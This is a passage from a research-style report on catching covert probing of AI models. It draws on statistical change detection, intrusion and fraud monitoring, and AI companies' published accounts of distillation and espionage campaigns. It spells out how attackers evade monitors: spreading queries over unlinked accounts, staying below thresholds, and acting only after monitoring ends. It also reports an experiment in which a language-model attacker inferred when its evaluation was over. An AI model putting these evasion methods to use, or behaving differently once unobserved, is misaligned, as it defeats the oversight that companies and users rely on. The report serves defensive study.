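For a safety classifier, the shift is a rise in the flag rate. With a normal rate of 1%, a flag has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so 770 units correspond to about 76 more flags than an honest user would collect over the same number of queries. The classifier flags 20% of the careless prober's queries, which is 0.19 extra flags per query. An account can therefore send at most about 400 such queries on average before the alarm, whatever fraction of its traffic they make up, as long as that fraction stays constant. If it sends nothing else, the alarm comes after about 26 queries.

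A limit of 400 is a serious obstacle to a search that needs 10,000 queries, but none to one that needs 20.

The limit also requires that useful queries look at least slightly unusual. Lo and Bloch (2026) make the corresponding assumption explicit in *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, where the roles are reversed and the prober tries to detect a change in a system without an observer noticing the probing. At each step, the prober takes either an innocent action or an active one that the observer might notice. Lo and Bloch show that staying hidden leaves only a small benefit from active probing, of order √|ln α|, where α is the prober's permitted chance of a false alarm. But they assume "no free passive sensing", meaning that innocent actions reveal nothing about the change. Without that assumption, the prober could learn from innocent actions alone and never risk detection.

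People who probe AI models can often use passive sensing without becoming easier to detect, because copying and decomposition attacks can both rely on ordinary questions. D is then zero, but each query still does damage, so total damage grows in proportion to the number of queries rather than its square root.

Each account that the company can't link to the others lets the attacker do up to another 770 units of damage. A thousand unlinked accounts could therefore do up to 770,000 units, whereas a single detector on their combined traffic would keep the limit at 770. Using more accounts also lets the attacker do the damage sooner. At a shift of one standard deviation, 32 accounts do about 770 units of damage in fewer than 800 queries, and they cost under $10 at the 30 cents per account used earlier. The square-root limit therefore matters mainly where accounts are expensive or the company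 can link them.

### Building the detector for the faintest attack that matters

The formulas assume the detector is tuned to the shift the attacker chose. If the true shift is less than half the expected one, the score drifts down even during the attack. Suppose γ is a million and the defender expects a shift of 1, but the attacker chooses 0.05. By the same continuous-time theory, the delay is about 330,000 observations, compared with 4,900 for a detector tuned to 0.05, and the damage is over 16,000 units instead of 245.

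*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) shows how to design a detector for an attacker who will choose the worst case. The defender lists the attacks worth catching, finds the one that looks most like normal behaviour, and builds an ordinary CUSUM for it. If that attack is the hardest on the list to distinguish from normal use in a suitably strong sense, no other detector with the same γ has a shorter worst-case delay over the whole list. Flag rates meet this condition, so if the defender wants to catch every prober with a flag rate of 2% or more, the right detector is the one built for 2%.

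In a simulation with γ at 1,000, Unnikrishnan and colleagues listed all shifts from 0.1 to 3. They compared the robust detector with the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR), which estimates the attack from the data. The last two columns show each delay multiplied by the shift.

| Shift | Delay, CUSUM tuned to the shift | Delay, robust | Delay, GLR | Damage, robust | Damage, GLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
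| 0.1 | 243 | 243 | 496 | 24 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 112 | 117 | 184 | 23 | 37 |
| 0.4 | 43 | 56 | 57 | 22 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 36 | 29 | 22 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 12.4 | 22 | 12 |

Under the robust detector, the attacker does almost the same damage whatever shift they choose. Each observation adds to the score roughly in proportion to the shift, so the alarm goes off at about the same accumulated shift each time. The GLR detector catches attacks with large shifts sooner but lets the attack with the smallest shift do twice as much damage.

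The robust detector is slow to catch bold attacks. At a shift of 1, it takes twice as long as a CUSUM tuned to that shift. The slowdown is similar for flags, where the detector built for 2% needs about 62 queries to catch the careless prober and the detector built for 20% needs 26.

The defender also has to be right that anything fainter than the faintest listed attack is harmless. Suppose γ is a million and the defender builds the detector for a shift of 0.1. The detector then limits the damage to about 150 units for any shift between 0.1 and 1. But if fainter attacks still do damage in proportion to μ, an attacker who uses a shift below 0.1 can do about 2,900 units. A detector built for a shift of 0.0033 limits the damage to about 770 units at every shift, but it takes about 650 observations to catch an attacker with a shift of 1.

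Unnikrishnan and colleagues also allow for mistakes about normal behaviour. In one example, up to a share ε of observations can come from any distribution, both before and after the change. The robust detector caps how much any single observation can raise or lower the score. The cap lengthened the delay from 10.4 observations to 11.3 when ε was 0.5%, and from 9.1 to 15.1 when ε was 5%. An AI company might well accept a longer delay to keep a few freak classifier scores from setting off alarms. However, the analysis assumes independent observations, so it doesn't cover an annoyed user who resends a flagged question.

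### Several time scales at once

To catch bold attacks quickly, a company can run a fast detector alongside a slow one and act on whichever raises the alarm first. If each has a γ of two million, the pair's false alarms are still at least about a million observations apart. The pair catches an attacker with a shift of 1 after about 26 observations instead of 650, while the limit on a patient attacker's damage rises from 770 units to about 1,090. The faster detection is worth the higher limit, and adding detectors for the shifts in between would have little further downside.

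Electricity grids face a similar problem, because attackers can feed false readings to the control centre. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) considers two ways of evading a CUSUM. The attacker can attack intermittently, pausing so that the score falls back, or persistently, keeping the attack smaller than the detector is designed to catch.

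The detector combines three tests and raises an alarm when any one of them does. A CUSUM test detects sustained attacks of the expected kind. A Shewhart-type test evaluates each observation alone, so it can catch a burst before the next pause. The third test compares the last 80 observations with the pattern expected in normal operation and requires no assumption about the attack.

Kurt and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with 23 meters. When the false readings were very small, the combination reduced the average delay from 48 time steps to 39, with false alarms about 15,000 steps apart. Against intermittent attacks, it did no better than the CUSUM alone when the defender tolerated frequent false alarms, but it missed far fewer attacks when false alarms had to be rare. This is probably because keeping false alarms rare requires a high CUSUM threshold, which gives an attacker more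 room to pause before reaching it.

The extra tests also raise false alarms, so the CUSUM needs a higher threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate the same. The combination was therefore slightly slower than the CUSUM alone at detecting ordinary attacks. Kurt and colleagues note that the third test generally needs more data than the other two, because it uses no knowledge of what an attack looks like.

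### Attackers who wait until nobody is watching

Combining time scales doesn't help if monitoring stops. If a company monitors new accounts closely for only their first thousand queries, an attacker just has to behave well for that long and then start probing.

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculates the effect of this in the related case of safety certification. An evaluator tests a robot or AI agent and certifies it if it behaves well enough. The attacker can interfere with the system's inputs but does nothing until the evaluator issues the certificate, so the evaluator sees exactly how the system behaves without an attack.

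Let p be the normal rate of safety violations, v the rate when the attacker interferes, and H the number of tasks that run without inspection after certification. If an unattacked system is certified with probability c, the attacker can cause H(v − p)c extra violations on average. With p at zero, v at 50%, c at 95% and H at 100, that is 47.5 violations. The test affects this number only through c, so a stricter test that passes unattacked systems just as often doesn't reduce the damage.

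Singh confirmed this with a simulated banking assistant, AgentDojo, which an attacker could mislead through its tools' responses. All 48 trials produced a certificate. Of the tasks that followed, 96 of 192 ended in a violation when the attacker interfered, compared with none of 191 when the attacker stayed inactive.

Singh then keeps the monitor running and lets it withdraw permission permanently. The monitor uses a mixture of H possible violation rates above a reference rate p₀, and stops the system when the average likelihood ratio reaches 1/α. An unattacked system whose violation rate never exceeds p₀ has at most probability α of being stopped within H tasks. Whatever the attacker does, the number of violations beyond the expected p₀ per task is at most

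√(½H[ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)]) + 1

for H of 8 or more. This is again a square root, apart from the logarithm, but it covers far more than the theorems of Ramtin and colleagues. It holds in every single run, not just on average, and it allows the attacker to change tactics at any moment while watching the monitor's score. Singh also proves that a monitor built for only one violation rate can let the excess grow in proportion to H, as the mistuned CUSUM did above.

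The formula is loose when violations are rare. If Singh's monitor counted an account's flags over 10,000 queries, with p₀ and α both at 1%, it would guarantee no more than 440 extra flags. Without a monitor, the careless prober would collect 1,900. The actual excess can be much lower than the guarantee. In two simulated robot tasks with a horizon of 100, Singh calculated a worst average excess of about 14 violations under the mixture, compared with 35 and 24 under the monitor built for a single rate.

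In a live test on AgentDojo, the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score. Without a monitor, the attacker caused an average of 12.00 violations in 24 tasks. The single-rate monitor reduced this to 4.71, and the mixture monitor reduced it to 3.81. Neither monitor stopped any of 48 unattacked runs.

Much of the improvement came from ending runs early, since under the mixture the assistant carried out only 12.21 tasks on average. But violations also fell from 50% to 31% of the tasks it carried out, which suggests the attacker held back to avoid the alarm.

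This guarantee requires a trustworthy record of violations. In AgentDojo, a program checks what happened to the simulated bank accounts. A company that watches for probing has only its classifier's output, and an attacker who can fool the classifier can keep violations out of the count. The guarantee also doesn't account for how bad each violation is, and a single successful jailbreak may be all the attacker wanted.

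### Hidden and delayed responses

Keeping γ secret helps the defender little. An attacker who misjudges γ by a factor of 100 in either direction will choose a shift that is ten times too large or too small, but still does about 270 to 320 units of damage, compared with 770 for a perfect guess. Hiding the score wouldn't lower the limit either, because an attacker who chooses a shift in advance needs no feedback.

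Hiding the score does matter against attackers who adjust as they go. Someone with a copy of the classifier can reproduce their own account's score, but not a score that also depends on other people's traffic. Kurt and colleagues make a similar point about the power grid, where an attacker would have to read every meter at all times to calculate the detector's score.

An attacker may still learn a lot from a partly hidden signal. In another of Singh's experiments, a language model controlled the attack but couldn't see whether the certificate had been issued. Before each task, it received a receipt that read "review" with probability 80% during the assessment and 20% afterwards. The attacker was in effect doing change detection on the evaluator. On average, it put the chance that the assessment was over at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared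 with 1.41 when the receipts were coin flips.

If every run without a clear outcome is counted against the finding, the difference shrinks to 0.28 and could be zero. The attacker's estimates are stronger evidence that it read the signal than the violations are. Even with coin flips, its estimate rose from 14% to 49%, because it knew roughly how long an assessment lasts. A company that hides its checks would therefore also need to vary their timing.

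Each receipt was very informative, with a D of 0.83. If the receipts had read "review" 55% of the time during the assessment and 45% afterwards, D would have been 0.02, and the attacker would have needed about 41 times as many receipts to become equally sure.

Delaying the response is another way to hide it. If a company waits before closing an account, the attacker can't easily tell which query led to the closure. But the attacker gets more answers in the meantime. Waiting another 500 queries adds 500 units of damage if the attacker is bold (a shift of 1), but fewer than two if the attacker is patient (a shift of 0.0033). Sending the suspect's queries to a stronger classifier during the wait can keep the damage from a bold attacker low.

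Less informative answers can help even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a search needs 300 of the careless prober's queries, which is within the limit of about 400 per account. If the company halves the information that each answer leaks, for example by withholding the model's word-by-word probabilities, Kaneko and Baldwin's results suggest that the search would need about 600 queries, too many for one account on average. Customers who rely on those probabilities would lose them too. A service that shows only the text of its answers has less left to withhold, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking needs only the verdict on each query.

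## What has fraud and intrusion monitoring shown?

Network operators and banks have watched for probing much longer than AI companies have, and many of their attackers were real criminals. They have tried Wald's test, CUSUM and pooled monitoring on real traffic, so their results show how well the theory holds outside a simulation.

### Port scans

Before breaking into an organisation's network, an attacker often runs a port scan, trying one address after another to find a vulnerable server. This is a simple probing campaign in which each answer reveals only whether a working server is there. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) applied Wald's test to those answers in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*.

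The researchers used 24-hour connection records from two research laboratories. At the larger, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, only about 4% of the 131,836 addresses were in use, so a scanner that picks addresses blindly fails nearly every time. An honest visitor usually follows a link or a known name to a server that exists. Apart from known attackers, most outside computers had either no failed connections or only failed ones. The researchers had planned to train a model on the addresses and services that attackers prefer, but they didn't need one because failed connections separated scanners from honest visitors so well.

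The test assumes that 80% of an honest visitor's connections succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. Each failure adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the score, and each success subtracts the same amount. With both error rates set at 1%, the thresholds are 4.6 and −4.6, so four failures in a row flag a computer and four successes in a row clear it. Only the first attempt to reach each address counts, so a user can't raise an alarm by retrying the same dead server.

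The table compares the test with two intrusion detection systems at the larger laboratory. Bro flagged any computer that tried 20 different addresses, and Snort flagged any that tried five within a minute.

| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners detected | 96% | 15% | 13% |
| Flagged computers that were scanners | 96% | 100% | 62% |
| Average addresses tried before the flag | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

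The 96% recall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had labelled most of those scanners as suspects based on a contact failure rate above 80%, and the test relies on the same failures. Jung and colleagues admit that this argument is nearly circular. The 129 scanners that Bro had already flagged at the two sites are a fairer check, and the sequential test caught all of them after at most six addresses each.

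It also flagged 33 of 2,811 honest computers (1.2%) at the larger laboratory and none of 96 at the smaller one. Twenty-nine of the 33 were web crawlers or proxies (machines that pass on requests from many users). Crawlers do scan the site, so more data would only have strengthened the evidence against them.

Early alarms helped the larger laboratory delay break-ins. It blocked the scanners that Bro flagged, and when the blocking failed, an attacker usually broke into a local computer within a few hours, instead of the days to weeks it took with blocking in place. But the sequential test flagged nearly 14,000 computers in one day, most of them probably infected with worms, and the laboratory couldn't block thousands of addresses a day.

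Jung and colleagues also explain how to evade the test. An attacker who knows of some working servers can mix connections to them into the scan, so that successes cancel out failures. In their simulation, the test never re-examined a computer it had cleared, so an attacker could have made four successful connections and then scanned freely. CUSUM would remove that loophole, but attackers could still benefit from alternating successes and failures.

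Failed connections may also have become weaker evidence of scanning. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that computers and services come and go on many modern networks, so honest visitors are more likely to try an address where nothing responds. If honest visitors' failure rate rose from 20% to 40%, D would fall from 0.83 to 0.33, and detecting a scanner would take about two and a half times as long.

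### Floods of connection requests

A flooding attack is meant to overwhelm a server rather than extract information from it. In *Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* (2002), Wang, Zhang and Shin used a CUSUM to detect floods of false connection requests. The server reserves memory for each request while it waits up to 75 seconds for a reply that never comes. Enough false requests fill that memory and leave no room for legitimate ones.

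Raw traffic is a poor signal because it rises and falls with the time of day. But nearly every honest connection that opens also closes, usually within seconds. The detector therefore counts openings minus closings over each 20-second period and divides by the usual number of closings. If X is the result, the rule is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + X_t − a),

where a is slightly more than X would average in normal use. A busy afternoon raises openings and closings together, so it hardly changes X.

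Wang and colleagues tested the rule on recorded traffic from a company and two universities. It raised no false alarms, but the recordings covered only a few hours, so that result alone can't rule out a false alarm every hour or two. The scores are more reassuring, because they were mostly zero and never came close to the threshold.

They then added ten-minute artificial floods to one university's outgoing traffic:

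| False requests per second | Floods detected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 70% | 8 minutes |
| 35 | 100% | 6 minutes |
| 50 | 100% | 95 seconds |
| 80 | 100% | 36 seconds |
| 100 | 100% | 20 seconds |

The delay grows sharply near 35 requests a second because at that rate the flood adds little more to the score than the rule subtracts. An attacker can exploit this by spreading a flood across many networks. Disabling a server behind a specialised firewall took about 14,000 requests a second, which an attacker could divide among 400 such networks at 35 each. With more networks, each share would be too small to detect reliably. A detector beside the victim monitors all the requests together, and detected a flood of 500 a second within 20 seconds.

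Attackers who knew the rule could also send a false closing message with each false opening message. This would keep the count balanced, but they would have to send twice as much traffic.

### Password guessing from thousands of machines

Password guessers learned long ago to stay below per-machine limits. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) described an attack on SSH, a common system for logging in to remote computers. One server received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. The attackers tried usernames in order, starting at "aaa", and were almost perfectly synchronized. According to *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013), a network of hijacked machines that worked in a similar way kept breaking into computers for several years.

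In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) looked for such attacks in the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory's login records from 2005 to 2012. They first removed the 7,476 machines that any simple rule would catch, those with at least 20 failures on one server within an hour and no success. They then counted failures across the whole site in blocks of 100 attempts, regardless of source.

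Honest users failed to log in about seven times per block. If logins were independent, the standard deviation of this count would be about 2.6, but in the data it was 4.2. Users differ, and someone who has just forgotten a password will probably fail again. Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the failure rate vary from block to block. A detector that assumed independence would have flagged some of this ordinary variation as attacks.

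They designed a CUSUM to detect ten extra failures per block. The site had about five blocks a day. At that rate, their calculation of how the threshold affects false alarms and delay comes to this:

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Blocks before an attack raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 month | 3 |
| 20 | 2 years | 5 |
| 30 | 55 years | 7 |
| 40 | 1,450 years | 9 |

Raising the threshold by ten makes false alarms about 26 times rarer and adds only two blocks to the delay, as the delay law predicts. Javed and Paxson chose a threshold of 20, at which detecting the attack would take about a day, or 50 wrong guesses.

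One false alarm every two years (3,720 blocks) would be about four over the whole period. Javed and Paxson give two a year and 16 in all, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. When they ran the detector on records from which they had removed the attackers, it raised 12 false alarms. That is close to the printed 16 but three times the corrected figure of about four, so even a model that allowed for varying failure rates predicted too few false alarms.

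An alarm on the site's total doesn't identify the attackers. Javed and Paxson first checked whether each alarm would still have occurred without the machine with the most failed logins. About three-quarters of the alarms would not have, so a single machine had caused them. For the rest, they ruled out any machine that had previously logged in successfully under the same username, or under one that differed by a single character. They then searched the remaining machines for signs of coordination, such as a shared list of target servers or usernames. They did much of this search by hand.

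This left 99 periods of apparent attack, nine of which were false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns, some of which lasted for weeks. The researchers identified 9,306 attacking machines and wrongly flagged only 37 legitimate ones. Two campaigns succeeded in breaking in, and the laboratory had apparently never noticed one of them. Another campaign used 88 machines to guess passwords for six usernames, all belonging to real accounts at the laboratory.

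These are among the best field results for CUSUM against a distributed campaign. But nobody knows how many campaigns it missed, and the researchers judged the alarms themselves. Detection was also easier because the site had only about 500 password logins a day, and an attack that added ten failures per block made up about a tenth of the traffic.

The problem is harder for large online services. Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, note that when a provider has hundreds of millions of accounts, attackers can send up to billions of guesses without trying any one account often enough to lock it. Providers also lack labelled examples of attacks, and the attacks keep changing.

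Their solution is to model only honest traffic. Suppose that a share α of all login requests is honest. For any feature x of a request, such as the browser version, the observed traffic is then a mixture:

Observed(x) = α Clean(x) + (1 − α) Abuse(x).

Rearranging this gives the odds that a request with feature x is malicious:

odds = Observed(x) / (α Clean(x)) − 1.

Herley and Schechter therefore don't need to know what the attack looks like, as long as they can estimate α and Clean(x). They estimate both by assuming that very few guesses succeed and that honest traffic changes slowly.

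For example, suppose a service sees 9,300 successful logins and 1,700 failures. If honest users fail 7% of the time, about 700 of the failures are honest, so the other 1,000 are guesses and α is 10/11. Now suppose one browser version accounts for 2% of honest logins but 10% of all requests. Honest users sent about 200 of those 1,100 requests and attackers sent 900. The odds that a request from that browser is malicious are therefore 4.5 to one, or about 82%.

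The calculation depends on successful logins, which provide a large sample of almost entirely honest traffic. If honest users changed browsers overnight, the service would misclassify them as attackers until it updated its estimate.

### The most harm an undetected attacker can do

Recall measures the share of attacks in a test set that a detector catches, but an adaptive attacker will choose an attack that the detector misses. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) propose a better measure for such attackers in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. They assume that the attacker knows the detector and always stays just below its threshold, and they calculate the most harm the attacker can do for each average time between false alarms.

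In factories and water plants, a computer reads sensors and controls valves and pumps. A detector can predict each reading from the physics of the plant and measure the error. A stateless test raises an alarm if one error is too large, while a stateful test, such as a CUSUM, also adds up small errors.

Suppose normal errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the operator accepts one false alarm per thousand readings. A stateless test must then allow errors of up to about 3.3. An attacker who forges the readings can keep each error just under that limit indefinitely, for a total error of almost 330 over 100 readings. A CUSUM that subtracts 1 from the size of each error has a threshold of about 5 at the same false-alarm rate. This limits the attacker to a total of about 105 over 100 readings, an average of only slightly more than 1.

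The same difference appeared at a test plant for purifying water. A pump adds acid when the pH, a measure of acidity, rises above 7.05, and should stop when it falls below 6.95. If the pH fell below 5, the water would damage the filters and pipes. Urbina and colleagues set both tests to a false-alarm probability of 1%. Both caught an attack that falsified the pH readings. When the attackers kept the pump running and falsified its status to read "off", only the stateful test raised an alarm.

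The stateful test also caught all of several other attacks that the researchers chose at random, but none of those attackers had tried to hide. The new measure is based on how much damage an attacker can do while escaping detection, so no detector scores perfectly. At the same rate of false alarms, stateful tests limited that damage better than stateless ones, which the vast majority of earlier papers had used.

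Urbina and colleagues plot the largest deviation an attacker can cause against the average time between false alarms. An operator who knows how much deviation the plant can withstand can read from the curve how many false alarms they must accept. The square-root limit on a covert attacker's damage gives the same kind of curve.

The measure suits an attempt to copy an AI model, because the company can count the useful answers an attacker collects before an alarm. A jailbreak is harder to measure this way. Urbina and colleagues note that attacks on information systems mostly either succeed or fail, while attacks on a plant can do any amount of damage. For a jailbreak search, a company could instead estimate the highest chance that any attacker succeeds before the alarm, at each false-alarm rate. It would have to let skilled attackers study the detector to make that estimate, since there are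 no laws of physics from which to calculate the worst case for a language model.

### Payment fraud and late labels

A login server can check a password immediately, but a bank often learns that a card payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder notices it weeks later. Some cardholders never notice, so the bank's records of honest payments include undetected fraud. In their 2002 review, *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand discuss this problem and describe methods that don't need payments labeled as honest or fraudulent. One of them, break-point analysis, compares an account's latest payments with its earlier ones, much as a change detector would do with activity on a stolen AI account.

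Banks also can't investigate every suspicious payment. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) studied over 75 million card transactions under realistic conditions, in which investigators can check only a few cards each day. The bank quickly learns whether those cards were used fraudulently, but has to wait for complaints about the rest.

The investigators' quick answers are a biased sample, because the detector selected which cards they checked. If the bank mixed these answers with the much larger number of late labels, they would have little influence, even though they show what fraudsters are doing now. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues got better results by training one classifier on the investigators' answers and another on the late labels, then combining their scores. They judged detectors by how many of the cards sent to investigators were compromised. This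 measure makes sense when staff time is the limit, but it doesn't count fraud that never reached an investigator.

Fraudsters also change their behaviour when they learn how a bank detects them. Bolton and Hand add that banks should keep their old detectors running alongside the new ones, because new criminals keep arriving who don't know which tricks have already failed. The same reasoning supports keeping filters for old jailbreak templates, which do nothing against experts but still stop beginners and take little compute to run.

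Card testing is the type of payment fraud most like a probing campaign. Criminals with a list of stolen card numbers make small purchases to find out which cards still work, and each attempt gives them one bit of information. Gautam Kedia of the payments company Stripe reported in May 2025 that a new detector had raised the share of card-testing attacks caught at large merchants from 59% to 97%. Older methods had already cut card testing by 80%, but the most inventive criminals were hiding their attempts among the payments of the largest merchants.

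Stripe trained a model on tens of billions of payments to turn each payment into a list of numbers. A second model takes these lists in sequence and classifies whether a slice of a merchant's traffic is under attack. The system therefore analyzes payments together, as the cluster monitor for AI requests does, and it works in real time on a live service. Kedia gave no false-positive rate with these figures, so the rise in recall is hard to judge. The 97% also leaves out any attack that nobody noticed, because Stripe could count an attack as missed only after finding out about it in some other way.

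### Why anomaly detection rarely left the laboratory

The successes above are exceptions. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why network operators rarely used anomaly detection after two decades of research. Most relied instead on signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks.

Sommer and Paxson's main explanation is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter is trained on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector is trained only on normal traffic and flags everything else as suspicious, although most unusual traffic is harmless. Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

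They also describe a "semantic gap" between the detector's output and what the operator needs to know. A detector may correctly report that a computer's traffic is unusual without showing whether anyone is attacking. Normal traffic varies enormously from hour to hour and from site to site. Researchers also had few realistic public data sets for testing detectors, and good results on an old or artificial data set were weak evidence of how a detector would perform elsewhere.

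Sommer and Paxson left open the possibility that machine learning could be useful here. They advised researchers to choose one kind of attack, explain why its traffic must differ from normal use, and examine the detector's mistakes in detail. The scan and password detectors, both of which Paxson helped to build, follow this advice. Each looks for one activity that involves guessing, which causes failures because most guesses are wrong.

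Newer work answers some of the objections. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos report that their method, which needs no examples of attacks, met its error limits on real network-security data where rival methods did not. But an alarm still means only that the traffic has become harder to predict. An operator would have to find out why, so the semantic gap remains.

That gap may be narrower for AI models. A network analyst often has only addresses, times and packet counts, while an AI company has the text of each request. A person or another model can read the flagged requests and judge whether they make sense together. This helps less with decomposition attacks, because each request looks harmless on its own.

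### A failed login and a refused prompt

The same detector needs far less evidence when honest users rarely produce the suspicious event. The table uses the first-order delay law with γ = 1,000,000, under the assumption that events are independent.

| Suspicious event | Rate for honest users | Rate for attackers | D | First-order delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed login | 7% | nearly 100% | 2.7 | 5 attempts |
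| Failed connection to a new address | 20% | 80% | 0.83 | 17 attempts |
| Flagged prompt, careless prober | 1% | 20% | 0.43 | 32 queries |
| Flagged prompt, careful prober | 1% | 2% | 0.0039 | 3,500 queries |

Failed logins reveal more than flagged prompts do, even though honest users fail to log in seven times as often as they trigger a flag. An attacker who doesn't know the password can't avoid failed guesses, but someone probing a model can trigger fewer flags by wording prompts more carefully. A decomposition attack may trigger no more flags than ordinary use does.

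A successful login is also better evidence of honest use than an answered prompt. Someone who enters the right password almost certainly has a right to the account, so Javed and Paxson could clear machines by their past logins, and Herley and Schechter could use successful logins as a sample of honest traffic. An answered prompt may be the jailbreak an attacker was looking for. A refusal is ambiguous too, because the refused prompt may come from a prober, a toxicologist, or someone who worded an innocent question badly.

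| | Logins and connections | Card payments | Prompts to an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious event | Failure | Unusual purchase or declined card | Flag or refusal |
| Meaning of a success | User probably has access rights | Card works, but a thief may hold it | Model answered, perhaps wrongly |
| When the defender learns the truth | Usually at once | Often weeks later | Often never |
| Honest users who resemble attackers | Crawlers, broken scripts | Travellers, people making unusual purchases | Security researchers, developers testing prompts |

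Some techniques carry over to AI models with little change. Before setting a threshold, an AI company can measure how much honest users' flag rates vary, since Javed and Paxson allowed for such variation and still got three times as many false alarms as their model implied.

Their two-stage method could also work, with a CUSUM to detect a campaign and a separate search for the accounts behind it. The company would have to run the CUSUM on small slices of traffic, such as all queries about one dangerous technique. A campaign that sends 50 queries a day would stand out in a slice of 500 as clearly as the password guessers did at Berkeley, but it would be too small to detect among a billion.

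The port-scan rule that counts only the first attempt at each address is harder to apply to AI models. An AI company could count only the first flag in each group of similar prompts, so that a user who resends a refused question isn't penalised twice. But an attacker who rewrites a prompt after each refusal also sends similar prompts, and the rule would discard the best evidence that the attacker is searching for one that works. The company might instead ignore exact repeats and count reworded prompts, but this would also penalise a developer who rewords a harmless prompt to get it past an overcautious filter.

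The lack of late labels is probably the hardest difference to overcome. A cardholder who sees a false charge on a statement has a reason to complain, and the bank then learns which payment its detector missed. Nobody receives a similar record of successful jailbreaks. The person harmed may never learn that an AI model was involved, and the attacker has reason to keep quiet. A company can create some labels by paying testers to run campaigns on its live service and counting how many it catches, but this measures recall only for the kinds of attack the testers think of.

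## What do AI companies do about campaigns, and what do they disclose?

AI companies have live traffic that most researchers lack, and they sometimes publish accounts of campaigns they have stopped. According to testimony by Mahmood, OpenAI sent a US House committee a memo on distillation in February 2026. Google has published a threat tracker on the subject. Anthropic has described some of its cases in enough detail that they can be used to test detection methods. These are a company's accounts of attacks it caught, so they can't show how many it missed.

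### From a blocked query to a banned account

The fastest safeguards are the classifiers that check each exchange, because they can block a request before the user gets an answer. Anthropic has built some of them specifically to detect distillation. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also describes checks on accounts. The company looks for metadata that suggests an account belongs to a proxy service, which resells Claude to people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, they can trigger a request for proof of identity. The company bans accounts that don't provide it.

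Other tools find patterns only after the exchanges end. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries into clusters, and shows analysts a description of each cluster instead of the conversations. For AI agents that operate a computer, Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. A reviewer can then see that thousands of harmless-looking clicks add up to advertising fraud, for example. Brown and colleagues rejected periodic clustering of all past conversations for their monitor because it would be too slow and expensive on live traffic.

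Human investigators handle the last stage. In one recent search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic sometimes holds off on banning a proxy service's accounts one by one while it tries to work out which organisation is behind them, so that it can act against the whole operation. In the meantime, the attacker can keep collecting exchanges. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to the Chinese company Alibaba between May and July 2026, or about 1.6 million a day if the campaign ran throughout. At that rate, an extra week of investigation would have given Alibaba over 11 million more. But an early ban achieves little if the attacker has replacement accounts ready. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic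 to a second pool.

Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading AI companies' layers of monitoring have had "mixed success". She thinks the monitoring is improving, but companies also want their products to be easy to use, which limits how strict the checks can be.

### Six campaigns as detection problems

The first case in the table comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the second from the February 2026 distillation disclosure, and the rest from the September report.

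| Campaign | Size | What gave it away | Time to discovery | What the attackers had by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, found September 2025 | About 30 target organisations | Sustained activity | Not given | A handful of break-ins, stolen data |
| MiniMax, reported February 2026 | Over 13 million exchanges | Volume and repetition; metadata identified the company | Not given, but before the new model's release | Training data |
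| Alibaba, May–July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Not given | Not given | Claude's reasoning, used to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot, May–July 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges | Not given | Not given | Answers for its own customers, training data |
| Chikungunya virus research, May 2026 | A platform with dozens of researchers | A blocked request and a military affiliation | Not given for the platform | Nothing from the blocked requests |
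| Bird flu research, found May 2026 | Thousands of messages | Not given | Up to several weeks | Help with planning and data analysis |

Anthropic attributes the espionage to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers ran teams of Claude Code agents, which did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. They gave each agent a small technical job that looked legitimate on its own, and told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

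Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic found the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. In its own report, Anthropic says "the sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them, and they probably combined the evidence from separate sessions during that stage.

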